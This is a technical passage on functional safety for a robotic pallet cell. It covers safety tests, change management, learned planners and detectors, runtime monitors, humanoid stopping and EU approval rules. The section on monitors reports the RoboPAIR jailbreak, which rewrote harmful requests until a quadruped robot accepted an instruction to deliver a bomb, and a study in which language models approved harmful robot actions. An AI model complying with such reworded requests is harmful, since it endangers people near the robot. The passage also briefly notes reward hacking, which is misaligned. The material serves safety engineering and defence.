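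The safety PLC can also check for signs that someone has bypassed a safeguard. If people normally open the gate six times an hour but the switch shows it shut for a whole shift, either boxes have stopped falling or somebody has bypassed the switch. Detecting a person inside while the gate registers as closed is stronger evidence of a bypass. In DGUV's survey, 72.4% of respondents favoured "intelligent" safeguards of this kind, and 66.9% wanted a clear commitment from management. The warehouse manager's commitment has to include accepting lower output until someone repairs a troublesome gate.

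### Tests and near misses

Periodic tests check for faults that the controller cannot detect. The intervals below are examples, and actual intervals should be based on the manufacturers' instructions, the risk assessment and the results of earlier tests.

| Test | Example interval | Result that keeps the cell off |
|---|---|---|
| Move a 30-millimetre test rod through the light curtain | Every day | The curtain misses the rod anywhere |
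| Open the gate while the arm is running | Every month | Anything keeps moving, or restarts when the gate closes |
| Switch off the vacuum pump with a box in the gripper | Every month | The box slips |
| Time the arm's stop at full speed, reach and load | Every three months | It takes longer than 0.6 seconds |
| Hold each joint with its brake alone | Every three months | The joint sinks |

Everyone stays out of the arm's reach during these tests. The brake test is necessary because the motors can hold the arm in normal operation, so a weak brake can go unnoticed until the power fails.

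A fault that starts at a random moment goes unnoticed for half the test interval on average. At 28,800 gate entries a year, a yearly test would leave people exposed to it for about 14,400 entries, and a monthly test for about 1,200. More frequent tests take more production time, so the integrator should make them quick, or people will skip them.

Technicians should record the measured value, not just a pass. Suppose the arm took 0.50 seconds to stop when new, 0.53 after six months and 0.56 after a year. All three results pass, but at this rate the arm will reach the limit of 0.6 seconds in another eight months. The maintenance team can replace the brakes before then.

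Near misses reveal problems that no scheduled test covers. In this cell they might include a colleague pressing reset while someone was still inside, a truck braking hard for a person at the opening, or a strip of tape on a muting sensor. In DGUV's survey, 27.1% of respondents knew of a near miss caused by defeating a safeguard, and 25.7% knew of an accident. A useful report includes what the person was trying to do, which safeguard worked or failed, and what prevented an injury. People will stop reporting near misses unless someone fixes the cause and tells the person who reported it.

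Punishment can also stop workers from reporting problems. KANBrief recommends penalties for defeating safeguards, and 48.8% of DGUV's respondents wanted tougher action from management, but a worker who expects a warning for bypassing a gate will not report that the gate jams. The employer can reasonably punish someone who hides a bypass or repeats it after the problem has been properly fixed, while protecting anyone who reports a problem. Few reports may mean only that people are keeping quiet, so the maintenance team should compare the reports with the PLC's log of stops and faults.

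### Changing the cell

Warehouses often change a cell after installing it, and later changes were the main cause of a fifth of the control-system incidents that HSE analysed. Management of change is the procedure for reviewing a change before anyone makes it. For example, if the warehouse wants the arm to lift boxes of 30 kilograms instead of 25, it would review that change first.

| Step | What people do |
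|---|---|
| Request | The warehouse manager writes down what should change, why, and for how long |
| Impact analysis | An engineer goes through the risk assessment and every safety function to find what the extra weight affects |
| Approval | Someone who is not responsible for output accepts or refuses the change |
| Retest | Technicians measure the stopping time with the new weight and repeat the gate, brake and gripper tests |
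| Records | The engineer updates the limits, drawings, settings checksum and lockout procedure, and the employer retrains the people affected |
| Way back | The integrator keeps the old program and settings, and decides beforehand which results would mean restoring them |

If the heavier boxes raise the arm's response time from 0.5 to 0.58 seconds, the light curtain must be at least (1,600 × 0.58) + 128 = 1,056 millimetres from the danger. It is 1,088 millimetres away, so it still passes. But the allowance for worn brakes has shrunk from 0.1 to 0.02 seconds, so the cell may fail within months. The approver could require more frequent stopping tests or a lower speed.

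When a machine is modified, people easily forget to update its lockout procedure. If new boxes need a stronger gripper with its own air supply, a technician who follows the old procedure will close one valve and leave the other open. HSE Network (2026), a trade publication, reports that HSE has investigated numerous injuries after incomplete isolation, typically because the procedure was out of date. The publication recommends flagging the procedure for review whenever a work order affects a machine's energy sources or isolation points.

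Restoring the robot's old settings is also a change. It does not repair brakes worn by the heavier boxes, so technicians have to measure the stopping time again.

Some repairs, such as replacing a contactor with the same model, need only a test instead of the full procedure. But a cheaper contactor with a shorter rated life changes the reliability calculation. The hardest changes to catch are those nobody regards as changes to the machine, such as a different pallet wrap, a new shelf beside the fence or a higher quota. As a practical rule, any change that alters an assumption in the risk assessment needs a review.

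Temporary changes need a safety review as much as permanent ones. The best-known example is the 1974 explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England. That spring, staff found a crack in one of six linked reactors. They removed the reactor and joined its neighbours with a temporary pipe to keep production going. The official Court of Inquiry found that nobody had calculated whether the pipe and its flexible joints could withstand the forces on them, and that the only drawing was a chalk sketch on the workshop floor. On 1 June the pipe gave way, and the explosion killed 28 people. Removing the cracked reactor was sensible, but the staff treated its replacement as a plumbing job. A technician who bypasses a broken gate switch "until Monday" is making the same kind of mistake on a smaller scale.

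Management of change assumes that a machine's behaviour changes only when a part wears or somebody decides to alter something. That decision gives people a chance to stop, review and retest. They have no such chance when a component keeps learning while it works, because its behaviour changes without anyone deciding to change it.

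## Adding a component that has learned its behaviour

A learned component is easier to manage if its supplier stops training it before delivery, because its behaviour then changes only when somebody installs a new version. Suppose the pallet cell gets a grasp planner of this kind, a neural network that uses the camera image to choose which box to lift, where to grip it and how to move the arm. The integrator first has to decide whether anyone's safety will depend on a learned component. The gate, the light curtain and the contactors protect people whatever the planner does, provided it stays outside the safety functions. The integrator could instead put a learned component inside a safety function, for example to detect people and trigger the stop.

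### How the standards sort learned components

In January 2024 ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report that offers guidance on artificial intelligence (AI) in safety systems but sets no requirements. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), the identical Indian edition, lists six usage levels. The last column of the table applies them to the pallet cell.

| Level | Role of the learned component | Example |
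|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make automatic decisions in the safety system | Network that detects people and triggers the stop |
| A2 | Works in the safety system but cannot make its decisions | Network that looks for signs of wear in a contactor |
| B1 | Helps to develop a function that can decide automatically | Language model that drafts the gate program |
| B2 | Helps with development, but the function cannot decide automatically | Language model that drafts a display of fault messages |
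| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | Planner whose dropped boxes bring people into the cell |
| D | Outside the safety function, and kept from affecting it | Network that forecasts tomorrow's deliveries |

TR 5469 also puts the technology into one of three classes:

- **Class I:** engineers can develop and check it with existing safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards cover part of the work, and known additional methods can cover the rest.
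- **Class III:** nobody yet knows methods that would reduce the risk enough.

The library code that runs a neural network can be Class I, while the network itself is more likely to be Class II or III. At Level D, the class does not matter and the component may keep learning in use. At every other level, the component has to finish learning during development, and there is no accepted route for Class III.

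The grasp planner may belong in Level C rather than Level D, even though it has no connection to the gate circuit, because TR 5469 gives as an example of Level C a technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. If the planner drops more boxes, people enter the cell more often, the contactors wear faster, and a colleague has more chances to press reset while someone is inside. The integrator should therefore count the entries and agree on a number above which the cell goes back to a fixed program.

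The same doubt applies to a system for ships that refuel with compressed hydrogen. In *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) trained two models to estimate the size of a leak and forecast where the gas will spread, so operators can act early. A separate conventional system shuts everything down when the gas reaches its flammable limit, whatever the forecast. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin class the models as Level D, but they hope early action will avoid shutdowns. That would change how often the shutdown system has to act, so Level C seems more accurate.

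In tests, the leak estimate was off by 0.052 grams per second on average, and the concentration forecast by about 0.018. The second figure appears to be a fraction of the volume, which would make the average error 1.8 percentage points. That may be accurate enough for an early warning, but because hydrogen becomes flammable at 4%, it is a strong reason to keep the separate shutdown. The test data also came from releases in an open-ended channel, because Flehmig and colleagues knew of no publicly available data from inside a ship.

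### What a learned safety function can be certified to

The general functional safety standard, IEC 61508, barely covers AI. According to Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, the 2010 edition lists AI as "not recommended" above SIL 1. The gate's PL e corresponds to SIL 3. The entry concerns the use of AI to correct faults, and it does not ban that use, because a developer may still justify the choice to an assessor.

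A third edition of *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* is close, and voting on its first part closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026). The draft scope in BSI's document of the same title includes Class I software, but includes Class II software only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440. For Class III, the draft covers the hardware that runs the software, but not the software itself.

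TS 22440 is the successor to TR 5469 and will contain requirements. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, its first part covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI-controlled machine, and AI used to design safety functions. TS 22440 is not finished. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, and Flehmig and colleagues still described TS 22440 as under development in October. The new IEC 61508 may therefore depend on a document that integrators cannot yet use.

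Machinery standards do not fill the gap. According to BSI, ISO/TR 22100-5, a report on machine learning in machinery, does not cover safety sensors or safety controls that use AI. *Functional Safety Of Artificial Intelligence For Machinery Applications* (2020), an American report from ANSI, does cover the use of AI to protect people. It also advises safety engineers and data scientists on how to talk to each other, which is useful because neither group usually knows the other's work.

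Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, objects that TR 5469 misdescribes learned components that control something, because it treats them as stores of knowledge that conventional software queries, for example to get a prediction. The learned flight controller that NASA tested in a modified F-15 fighter instead changed the commands to the control surfaces and received the results through the movement of the aircraft. Ladkin quotes wording that differs from the published text, so part of the objection may be out of date. The distinction still matters for the pallet arm, because each command changes the situation in which the planner gives the next one, so engineers cannot judge commands one at a time.

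### A simple monitor over a learned planner

In the 1990s Lui Sha, then at Carnegie Mellon University, developed the Simplex architecture for using a complicated controller that nobody can fully verify. The complicated controller normally runs the machine, and a simple controller that engineers can verify is always ready to take over. A runtime monitor watches the machine and switches to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the machine safe.

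In the pallet cell, the grasp planner is the complicated controller and an ordinary controlled stop can be the simple one. The monitor checks two limits, a top speed of 1,500 millimetres per second and a boundary that the arm and its box may not cross. The light curtain's distance of 1,088 millimetres depends on both limits. It would be too short if the planner moved the arm too fast to stop in time or swung a box further towards the opening than planned. The monitor needs only the joint positions, so it works even if the camera image is unusable. Robot makers already supply safety functions of this kind, although the integrator has to check that their performance level is high enough.

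The monitor must act before the arm reaches the boundary. With the reaction time of 0.2 seconds and the deceleration from the separation-monitoring example, an arm moving at a steady 500 millimetres per second needs 125 millimetres to stop. But the planner is still in control during the reaction time and may be speeding the arm up. If the arm can accelerate as quickly as it can brake, it reaches 1,500 millimetres per second in those 0.2 seconds. It travels 200 millimetres while accelerating and 225 while braking, for a total of 425.

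| Speed when the monitor decides | Room needed at constant speed | Room needed if the planner accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 mm/s | 0 mm | 200 mm |
| 500 mm/s | 125 mm | 425 mm |
| 1,000 mm/s | 300 mm | 500 mm |
| 1,500 mm/s | 525 mm | 525 mm |

A monitor that used the middle column could let the arm overshoot the boundary by 300 millimetres, so the switching rule has to use the last column, which assumes the worst command the planner could give. TR 5469 states more generally that a simple limit on a controller's output is usually unsuitable for a machine with inertia, and that the monitor has to make sure the machine can still reach a safe state.

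This cautious rule reduces performance because the arm cannot start a movement, even a slow one, within 200 millimetres of the boundary. If the limits are too tight, the limiter largely determines how the arm moves, and the warehouse gets little benefit from the learned planner. Shortening the reaction time to 0.05 seconds reduces the 425 millimetres in the table to 88.

A later technique, shielding, corrects individual actions but leaves the planner in control. Engineers write down a safety rule and a model of the machine, and an algorithm works out which actions could break the rule, in much the same way that supervisory control theory is used to design interlocks. If the planner picks a forbidden action, the shield replaces it with a permitted one. Engineers can also use a shield during training to keep the component from damaging anything while it learns. The guarantee depends on the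 model being accurate. If the model assumes a 25-kilogram box and the gripper picks up two boxes stuck together, the arm may need more room to stop than the model predicts.

### What a monitor misses

The monitor protects against dangers that someone has expressed as limits. It would not stop the planner from slowly pulling out the bottom box of a stack, or from picking up a box cutter that a worker left on the pallet. A push of 20 newtons is well within the force limit for a trapped hand, but the same push through a blade can cut deeply, and a monitor of speed and position does not check pressure.

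These gaps matter more as robots accept a wider range of instructions. Some robots use a language model to turn a spoken or written request into a list of steps. Others use a vision-language-action model to convert camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Either kind can carry out a harmful task without moving fast or pushing hard.

In 2024, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania built RoboPAIR, a program that rewords harmful requests until a robot's language model accepts them. It succeeded against all three systems they tried, including a four-legged Unitree Go2, which accepted an instruction to deliver a bomb, a task a robot can do at walking pace. In 2025, a team from King's College London and Carnegie Mellon found that some language models rated it acceptable for a robot to take away a person's mobility aid or brandish a kitchen knife at office workers. This study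 tested the models' answers, not physical robots, and newer models may refuse more often. It still shows that a language model's judgement cannot replace a safeguard.

The Pennsylvania group then built RoboGuard (2025), which monitors a robot's plans. A separate, protected language model turns general rules into precise ones for the robot's surroundings, and conventional logic changes any plan that breaks them. Under attack, the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out fell from 92% to below 2.5%, and safe plans still worked. This is a large improvement, but a rate of 2.5% would still let through one unsafe plan in 40, and safety depends on the protected language model, which is itself a learned component.

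The pallet cell has simpler remedies. The integrator can restrict the planner to a fixed list of jobs and fit suction cups that cannot easily hold a knife. The fence provides most of the protection, because a badly chosen movement cannot injure people who are out of reach. A robot that works among people in an open aisle lacks this protection.

### A learned detector that triggers the stop

Before the arm restarts, something has to confirm that nobody is behind the pallet. A laser scanner reacts to anything in its field, so a fallen box keeps the arm stopped just as a person does. A camera with a trained network could tell the two apart. But if the arm is allowed to restart because the network has found nobody, the network is part of the safety function.

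PFHD covers only random failures, and a network's errors are systematic. If a network misses a person in one image, it will miss that person in the same image every time, and so will every copy of it. Unlike ordinary software, it has no faulty line of code for a programmer to correct. TR 5469 warns that training data added to address one risk can also affect how the network handles others, so testers have to repeat all their tests after each correction.

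Engineers also cannot calculate a failure rate by multiplying error rates per image unless the errors are independent. Suppose the network misses people in 1% of images and checks ten images before each restart. If the errors were independent, it would miss someone in all ten about once in 10²⁰ attempts. But a person crouching in a dark jacket looks almost the same in all ten images. If the network consistently fails to recognise one person in every 100, checking ten images is no better than checking one, and it would miss people in about 288 of the 28,800 entries a year.

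A rough calculation shows how far this is from the gate circuit. To stay within the limit for PL e at six entries an hour, the network could miss no more than one person in 60 million. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, the supplier would need about 180 million independent entries without a miss.

Assessors therefore need other evidence, starting with the conditions in which the detector will work: how bright the cell is, how high the camera hangs, what people wear, and whether steam or dust can cover the lens. TR 5469 then suggests four questions about the data:

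- Do they include every dangerous situation from the risk assessment?
- Do they cover the reasonable variations of each one?
- Are there enough varied test cases for each?
- Does the result stay the same when the image changes in ways that should not matter?

Error rates need to be separate for each condition, because an average can hide the dangerous cases. The figures below are invented.

| Person in the test image | Images | Missed | Miss rate | Share of real entries |
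|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing in good light | 90,000 | 9 | 0.01% | 40% |
| Bending over a box | 9,000 | 11 | 0.12% | 50% |
| Crouching behind a pallet | 1,000 | 30 | 3% | 10% |
| **All** | **100,000** | **50** | **0.05%** | **100%** |

The supplier could truthfully advertise a miss rate of 0.05%. In this cell, where people go in to pick things up, the rate would be about 0.37%, seven times as high. Adding more pictures of people standing up would improve the advertised figure without making anyone safer. Even if the network had missed none of the 1,000 crouching people, its true miss rate for them could still be as high as 0.3%.

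The detector also has to cope with images unlike any in its training data. TR 5469 notes that networks often give wrong answers with high confidence, so the confidence score is not a reliable way to identify these images. A second network trained on the same pictures is likely to miss the same people. A different kind of sensor, such as a radar that does not depend on light, is a better check.

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 shows the risk of replacing an independent system with a learned one. As Ladkin recounts, Uber had disabled the automatic braking that Volvo had built into the experimental car. The car's sensors detected a woman walking her bicycle across the road, but Uber's software kept changing its classification of her over the last five seconds and did not brake until a fraction of a second before the collision.

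The safest way to use a learned detector in the pallet cell is to let it stop the arm but never authorise a restart. A conventional sensor and the two-step reset still control when the arm may move. If the network misses someone, the cell is no less safe than it was without the network, as long as people have not come to rely on it. A fallen box would still block a restart, so this arrangement gives up the main attraction of the camera, but it requires only evidence that the supplier can provide. A supplier who wants the detector to authorise restarts also faces stricter approval in Europe.

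### Turning the evidence into an argument

AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems, is a method from the University of York for organising evidence about a learned component. It has six stages: defining the component's role in the system's safety, setting its requirements, preparing data, training the component, verifying it and deploying it. At each stage the developers write down a claim, the evidence for it and why the evidence is sufficient. If a requirement is not met, they return to an earlier stage.

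For the person detector, engineers at the data stage would check whether the pictures came from the same type of camera as the one in the cell, whether the labels are correct, whether rare postures appear often enough, and whether the pictures cover all the conditions in which the detector will work. AMLAS calls these properties relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness.

The original method assumes that the component learns from a fixed set of labelled examples. In reinforcement learning, a component creates its own data by trying actions, usually in a simulator, and receiving a numerical reward for good results. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method for this case as AMLAS-RL. Plans for training, testing and verification replace the data sets, and the simulator has to meet the requirements that applied to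 the pictures. A separate team writes the verification plan, which the developers are not allowed to see.

The test case was a simulated delivery vehicle that had to reach a goal before its energy ran out, avoid an obstacle and spend little time in unsafe zones. The developers tested the vehicle in 1,000 random layouts, and it passed. The verification team ran 500 more random layouts, and then 250 in which the vehicle started 20 to 30 centimetres from the obstacle.

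| | Requirement | Developers' test | Random verification | Start near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal in time | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

In the last group, the vehicle failed two of its three requirements, and Imrie and colleagues recommend returning to the data stage. The problem had been hard to see in the random tests because few of them started in a difficult place.

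Some of the passes are also weaker than they look. With 1,000 trials, a result of 60.2% is compatible with a true rate of about 57 to 63%, so it does not establish that the vehicle reaches its goal at least 60% of the time. The requirement on unsafe zones applied to each mission, but the tests compared it with an average, and an average of 16 steps can include many missions of more than 20. The team also used a model checker, but the formulas as printed mix up reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle. This is probably a slip in the write-up, because the reported results make sense only if the two are swapped. A separate reviewer should still look for this kind of mistake, which is easier to find when the method requires developers to write everything down.

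Imrie and colleagues also warn that a component may earn a high reward in a way nobody wanted, for example by always driving in reverse, which could be dangerous depending on how the vehicle carries its load. None of the three requirements would detect this behaviour. They suggest that the team might add a shield if the vehicle failed after installation.

### A robot that falls when the power goes off

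The monitor and the detector can both depend on the pallet arm being safe once it has stopped and lost power, but a walking robot is not safe in that state. Ding and colleagues studied this problem with a Unitree G1, a small humanoid that carried a one-inch cube between two workstations in a 3 by 1.5 metre space. A conveyor closed off most of the sides, and a light curtain guarded the open one.

The stop function used certified parts where possible. A light curtain and an emergency stop button were connected to a safety PLC, which sent the stop command to the robot by radio. The system had no contactors. A second PLC, running as software on the robot's ordinary onboard computer, received the command and told the balancing controller to stop walking and stand still.

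| Step | Time | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain responds | 11 ms | Data sheet |
| Safety input passes on the signal | 4–10 ms | Settings |
| Safety PLC runs its program | 15–40 ms | Measurement |
| Radio carries the command | 30–39 ms, or up to 192 ms before the time-out | Measurement and settings |
| Robot's computer receives it | 5–20 ms | Measurement |
| Robot comes to a balanced stand | 300–1,000 ms | Measurement |

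Ding and colleagues give a worst case of about 1.1 seconds, which matches the sum only if the radio takes 39 milliseconds. A safety distance has to allow for the full time-out, which brings the total to about 1.27 seconds, close to the slowest stop in their communication tests. A person walks about 2 metres in that time, more than the shorter side of the workspace. The curtain would have to be even further away if the robot could walk towards it, so the team restricted the robot's route and speed.

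The balancing controller accounts for most of the stopping time, and engineers cannot simply speed it up. A robot with both feet on the ground can stop quickly, but one in the middle of a step usually has to put its foot down first, because stopping too abruptly could knock it over. The safety distance therefore has to allow for the point in the stride at which the robot takes longest to stop. Ding and colleagues have not yet measured how stopping distance varies with speed.

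The certified parts end at the radio. The onboard computer is not safety-rated, so even the software that receives the command cannot count towards a performance level. The rest depends on the maker's proprietary balancing controller, which has no failure rate, no diagnostic coverage and no established behaviour when something in it fails. The controller also has to keep working after the stop, whereas brakes hold the pallet arm without any software.

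The category of the stop is uncertain. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare it to category 1, but the robot stays powered after stopping, which fits category 2 better. ISO 13850 allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, so the robot's balanced stand may not qualify.

The team added an obstacle stop based on the robot's own laser sensor but left it out of the safety argument because they could not show how reliable or independent it was. They also describe research on a learned monitor that predicts whether the robot can still stop without falling, and intervenes while it can. The monitor applies Sha's switching rule, using a learned prediction instead of a calculated braking distance. It may prevent falls, but it does not establish the missing failure rate.

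A warehouse that wants a humanoid to unload pallets can avoid much of the problem by treating it like the arm. The gate would stay locked until the robot had sat down on a stand, and contactors would then cut its power. A seated robot cannot fall over, so the ordinary calculation for the gate applies again. The fence would have to be strong enough, or far enough away, that a falling robot could not hurt anyone outside. However, many buyers want a humanoid so that it can work beside people, and this arrangement rules that out.

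Standards for that use do not exist yet. Ding and colleagues found no dedicated safety standard for industrial humanoids in August 2026. ISO started work in 2025 on ISO 25785-1, which is meant to cover industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, whether they have legs or wheels. ISO will have to decide what evidence would justify relying on a balancing controller in place of a pair of contactors.

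## Approving machines that change after they are installed

The site acceptance test approves the pallet cell as it is on the day of the test. Management of change keeps that approval valid as long as people can tell what each alteration affects. If a programmer changes one line of the gate program, an engineer can trace which outputs depend on it and retest those. Retraining the grasp planner changes millions of internal numbers, and nobody can trace their effects this way. A version that drops fewer boxes overall may still grip torn boxes in a worse place than before.

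Remote updates spread mistakes faster. A technician who fits the wrong contactor endangers people at one cell, but a supplier that sends out a bad model overnight can put the same fault into 1,000 cells before the morning shift. A component that learns in use changes without anyone releasing a new version to test or deciding to install one.

An approval can also go out of date while the machine stays the same. If the warehouse switches from cardboard boxes to glossy plastic crates, a frozen planner receives images unlike those in its tests. *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposal for supervising robots after installation, distinguishes this from a change in the robot. It recommends restricting what a robot may do if the robot has changed for the worse, and recertifying it or revising the conditions it is certified for if its surroundings have changed. The pallet cell needs both responses,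 because the crates will keep arriving during the new tests.

### Three kinds of change

| | New frozen version | Tuning within fixed limits | Unrestricted learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | The supplier retrains the planner and installs version 12 | The arm adjusts its own speed and suction between set values | The planner retrains itself on each day's lifts |
| What to recheck | Everything the planner's tests covered | The worst combination of values, once | Everything, continually |
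| Who decides | Someone not responsible for output, before each installation | The same person, once, in advance | Nobody |
| How a harmful change would show | Worse test results than the last version, or more dropped boxes | A setting that stays at its limit, or more dropped boxes | Only through its effects, such as near misses |

A new frozen version is the easiest to manage, because engineers can test it before it moves a real arm.

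Approval can allow for tuning if it covers the whole range of settings. Suppose the software may set the arm's speed between 800 and 1,500 millimetres per second and its suction between 60 and 90% of full power. Testers can try the four combinations of extremes, of which the highest speed with the weakest suction is probably the worst. They also need to try some values in between, in case the gripper shakes at a middle speed. This approach does not work for a neural network, because even twenty settings have about a million combinations of extremes and a network has millions of settings. The limits therefore have to apply to what the arm does and be set in a safety controller that the learning software cannot alter.

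Unrestricted learning is acceptable only where nobody's safety depends on the component. TR 5469 allows learning in use only at Level D, and the planner probably belongs in Level C. The supplier can still use the daily data to train a copy away from the cell, then freeze that copy and deliver it as a new version.

### A monthly update to the grasp planner

Suppose the supplier does this every month without changing the runtime monitor, which limits the arm's speed and position. The table shows which evidence remains valid after the update, and which would remain valid if the supplier changed the learned person detector instead.

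| Evidence | New grasp planner | New person detector |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of the gate circuit | Survives, if people enter no more often | Survives |
| Proof that the program gives no motion command while the gate is open | Survives | Survives |
| Stopping time and light curtain distance | Survives, if the arm lifts no more weight | Survives |
| Tests of the speed and position monitor | Survives | Survives |
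| Tests for dropped boxes and falling stacks | Lost | Survives |
| Miss rates for people standing, bending and crouching | Survives, if stacks hide no more of the cell | Lost |
| Time the detector takes to signal a stop | Survives | Lost |

The monitor's tests remain valid with a new planner because they were designed for the worst command any planner could give. But the monitor does not weigh the boxes, so if the new planner lifts two at a time, the arm may take longer to stop than the technician measured.

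How often people enter also needs checking. If the new version drops so many boxes that people go in 12 times an hour instead of six, each contactor's mean time to dangerous failure halves to about 226 years. The gate's calculated failure rate rises from 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ to about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is still well within PL e. The greater danger is that a colleague pressing reset has twice as many chances to overlook someone inside.

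The monthly check can therefore be short. Engineers repeat the planner's tests with torn boxes, tall stacks and anything else that has caused trouble before. A technician compares the checksum to confirm that the update did not change the safety settings. The warehouse also counts entries for the first few weeks.

### When the person detector changes

After the person detector is retrained, most of the evidence that it works no longer applies. If the detector can only stop the arm, the cell can keep running while engineers test the new version, because the gate, the conventional sensor and the two-step reset still protect people. If the detector authorises restarts, a conventional sensor has to take over until the tests are complete. To demonstrate PL e by testing alone, the detector would have to catch about 180 million entries without a miss, and no supplier could repeat that test every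 month.

A more accurate detector can be less safe if it is slower. If it takes 0.1 seconds longer to process an image, a person walks another 160 millimetres before the arm receives the stop signal.

Average results can hide new mistakes too. Suppose engineers show both versions the same 1,000 pictures of people crouching behind a pallet, with these invented results:

| | New version detects the person | New version misses the person |
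|---|---|---|
| **Old version detects the person** | 962 | 8 |
| **Old version misses the person** | 18 | 12 |

The new version misses 20 people instead of 30, but the difference could be due to chance. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 would occur about one time in 13. The engineers should also look at the eight people whom only the old version detected. If all eight are wearing the warehouse's new orange jackets, the update has made the cell more dangerous for the people who work there.

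### Ways to keep an approval valid

The simplest option is to freeze the component for as long as it is in use. This suits a person detector inside a safety function, because the evidence used to approve it stays valid while the surroundings stay the same. Freezing also leaves known faults and security holes in place, so the supplier still needs a procedure for urgent corrections.

Another option is to approve a range of changes in advance. Eide and Holt point to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which does this for medical devices through "predetermined change control plans". The maker describes the changes it plans, how it will test them and what effects they might have. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. A similar plan for the grasp planner might allow retraining on new pictures of boxes, provided that the network and camera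 stay the same and each new version passes a fixed set of tests.

Comparing each version with the last is useful, but small losses can add up. If the rule accepts a version that drops up to 5% more boxes than the one before it, then after a year of monthly updates the planner could be dropping about 80% more than it did at the start. Engineers should therefore also compare each version with the one they originally approved.

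Releasing an update in stages limits the damage from faults that the tests missed. The new planner first runs in the background, choosing grips from the same images while the old version moves the arm. Engineers can see where the two versions choose different grips, but they cannot tell whether a new grip would have held. The supplier then installs the new version in one cell, then in ten, and finally everywhere.

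One cell is enough to reveal a common problem. At six entries an hour, 16 hours a day and six days a week, the warehouse expects 576 entries a week, give or take about 24 by chance. A version that raised the number by 20%, to about 691, would be easy to notice. Rare problems are much harder to detect. If a fault topples a stack into the truck opening on average once a year in each cell, there is a 43% chance that it won't happen at all while ten cells run for a month.

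The supplier also needs a way to restore the old version and a set condition for doing so, such as more than 650 entries in a week. The old version must suit the boxes now arriving, so if the packaging has changed, the fixed program may be the safer fallback.

All this evidence can go into a safety case, which is a written argument that the machine is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. If each claim is labelled with the software versions its evidence came from, engineers can tell which claims need new evidence after an update. A new planner would require new evidence that "stacks do not fall into the truck opening", but not that "the arm stops when the gate opens".

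Eide and Holt's proposal, from November 2026, would make this checking continuous. At approval, engineers define a region B of acceptable behaviour and conditions. During operation, they measure how far the system's current state S(t) is from that region:

Δ(t) = d(S(t), B)

The distance is zero while the system stays inside the region. If the distance exceeds a set margin, the operator has to respond, for example by restricting the robot's tasks. Eide and Holt accept that nobody can measure this distance as a single number, so the operator would track several indicators instead.

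Some of their rules would work well in the pallet cell. The robot is judged by its worst confirmed result rather than its average, and every confirmed failure becomes a compulsory test for later versions. Restrictions take effect automatically, but only people can lift them. A suspended robot first works with a person confirming each important action, then works under full supervision, and regains its permissions only after an audit.

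Eide and Holt did not test any of this on a robot, in a simulation or on recorded data. They give no thresholds or rates of false or missed alarms, so an integrator could not yet set up the system from their paper. They also leave open whether withdrawing a robot's permission is a safety function that needs a performance level. In the pallet cell, it would be one if a failure to withdraw permission could raise the risk of injury, and ordinary monitoring software would then not be reliable enough.

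### When an update makes the warehouse a manufacturer

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will settle some of these questions in Europe when it starts to apply on 20 January 2027. Under the regulation, anyone who carries out a "substantial modification" takes on the manufacturer's legal duties for the affected machine, including a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the machine meets the law.

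A change, physical or digital, is substantial only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- It requires either new guards or protective devices that involve modifying the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

| Change to the pallet cell | Substantial? | Reason |
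|---|---|---|
| Monthly planner update that the integrator planned and assessed | No | The manufacturer foresaw it |
| Another firm's planner, which makes a second light curtain necessary | Yes | It is unplanned and riskier, and someone has to connect the curtain to the safety PLC |
| Another firm's planner, which makes a fixed screen necessary | Probably not | The screen needs no change to the safety control system |
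| Replacement of a worn contactor with the same model | No | It is a repair that leaves the cell compliant |

The third case shows a weakness in the definition. The new planner raises the risk in this case too, but the legal result depends on how that risk is remedied. As an employer, the warehouse still has to protect its workers, and it should review the change just as thoroughly.

An integrator might try to avoid the rule by declaring every future update "foreseen". The explanatory recitals in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) make this harder, because under them the first risk assessment should cover foreseen software updates. A plan that lists the permitted changes and their tests would be much better evidence of that than a note that "the supplier may update the model", which contains no assessment of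 risk. Under the recitals, whoever modifies one machine also need not repeat the tests on unaffected machines in the same installation.

### Who has to assess a learned safety function

Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves. For the categories in Part A of Annex I, the Regulation requires a notified body, which is an independent assessor authorised by a member state. These categories include safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function, and similar systems built into a machine. The grasp planner is outside Part A because it performs no safety function, but the person detector may be covered.

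The notified bodies have agreed to assess only the built-in learning system, not the whole machine, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026). The integrator would therefore submit the detector for this assessment without the arm or the fence.

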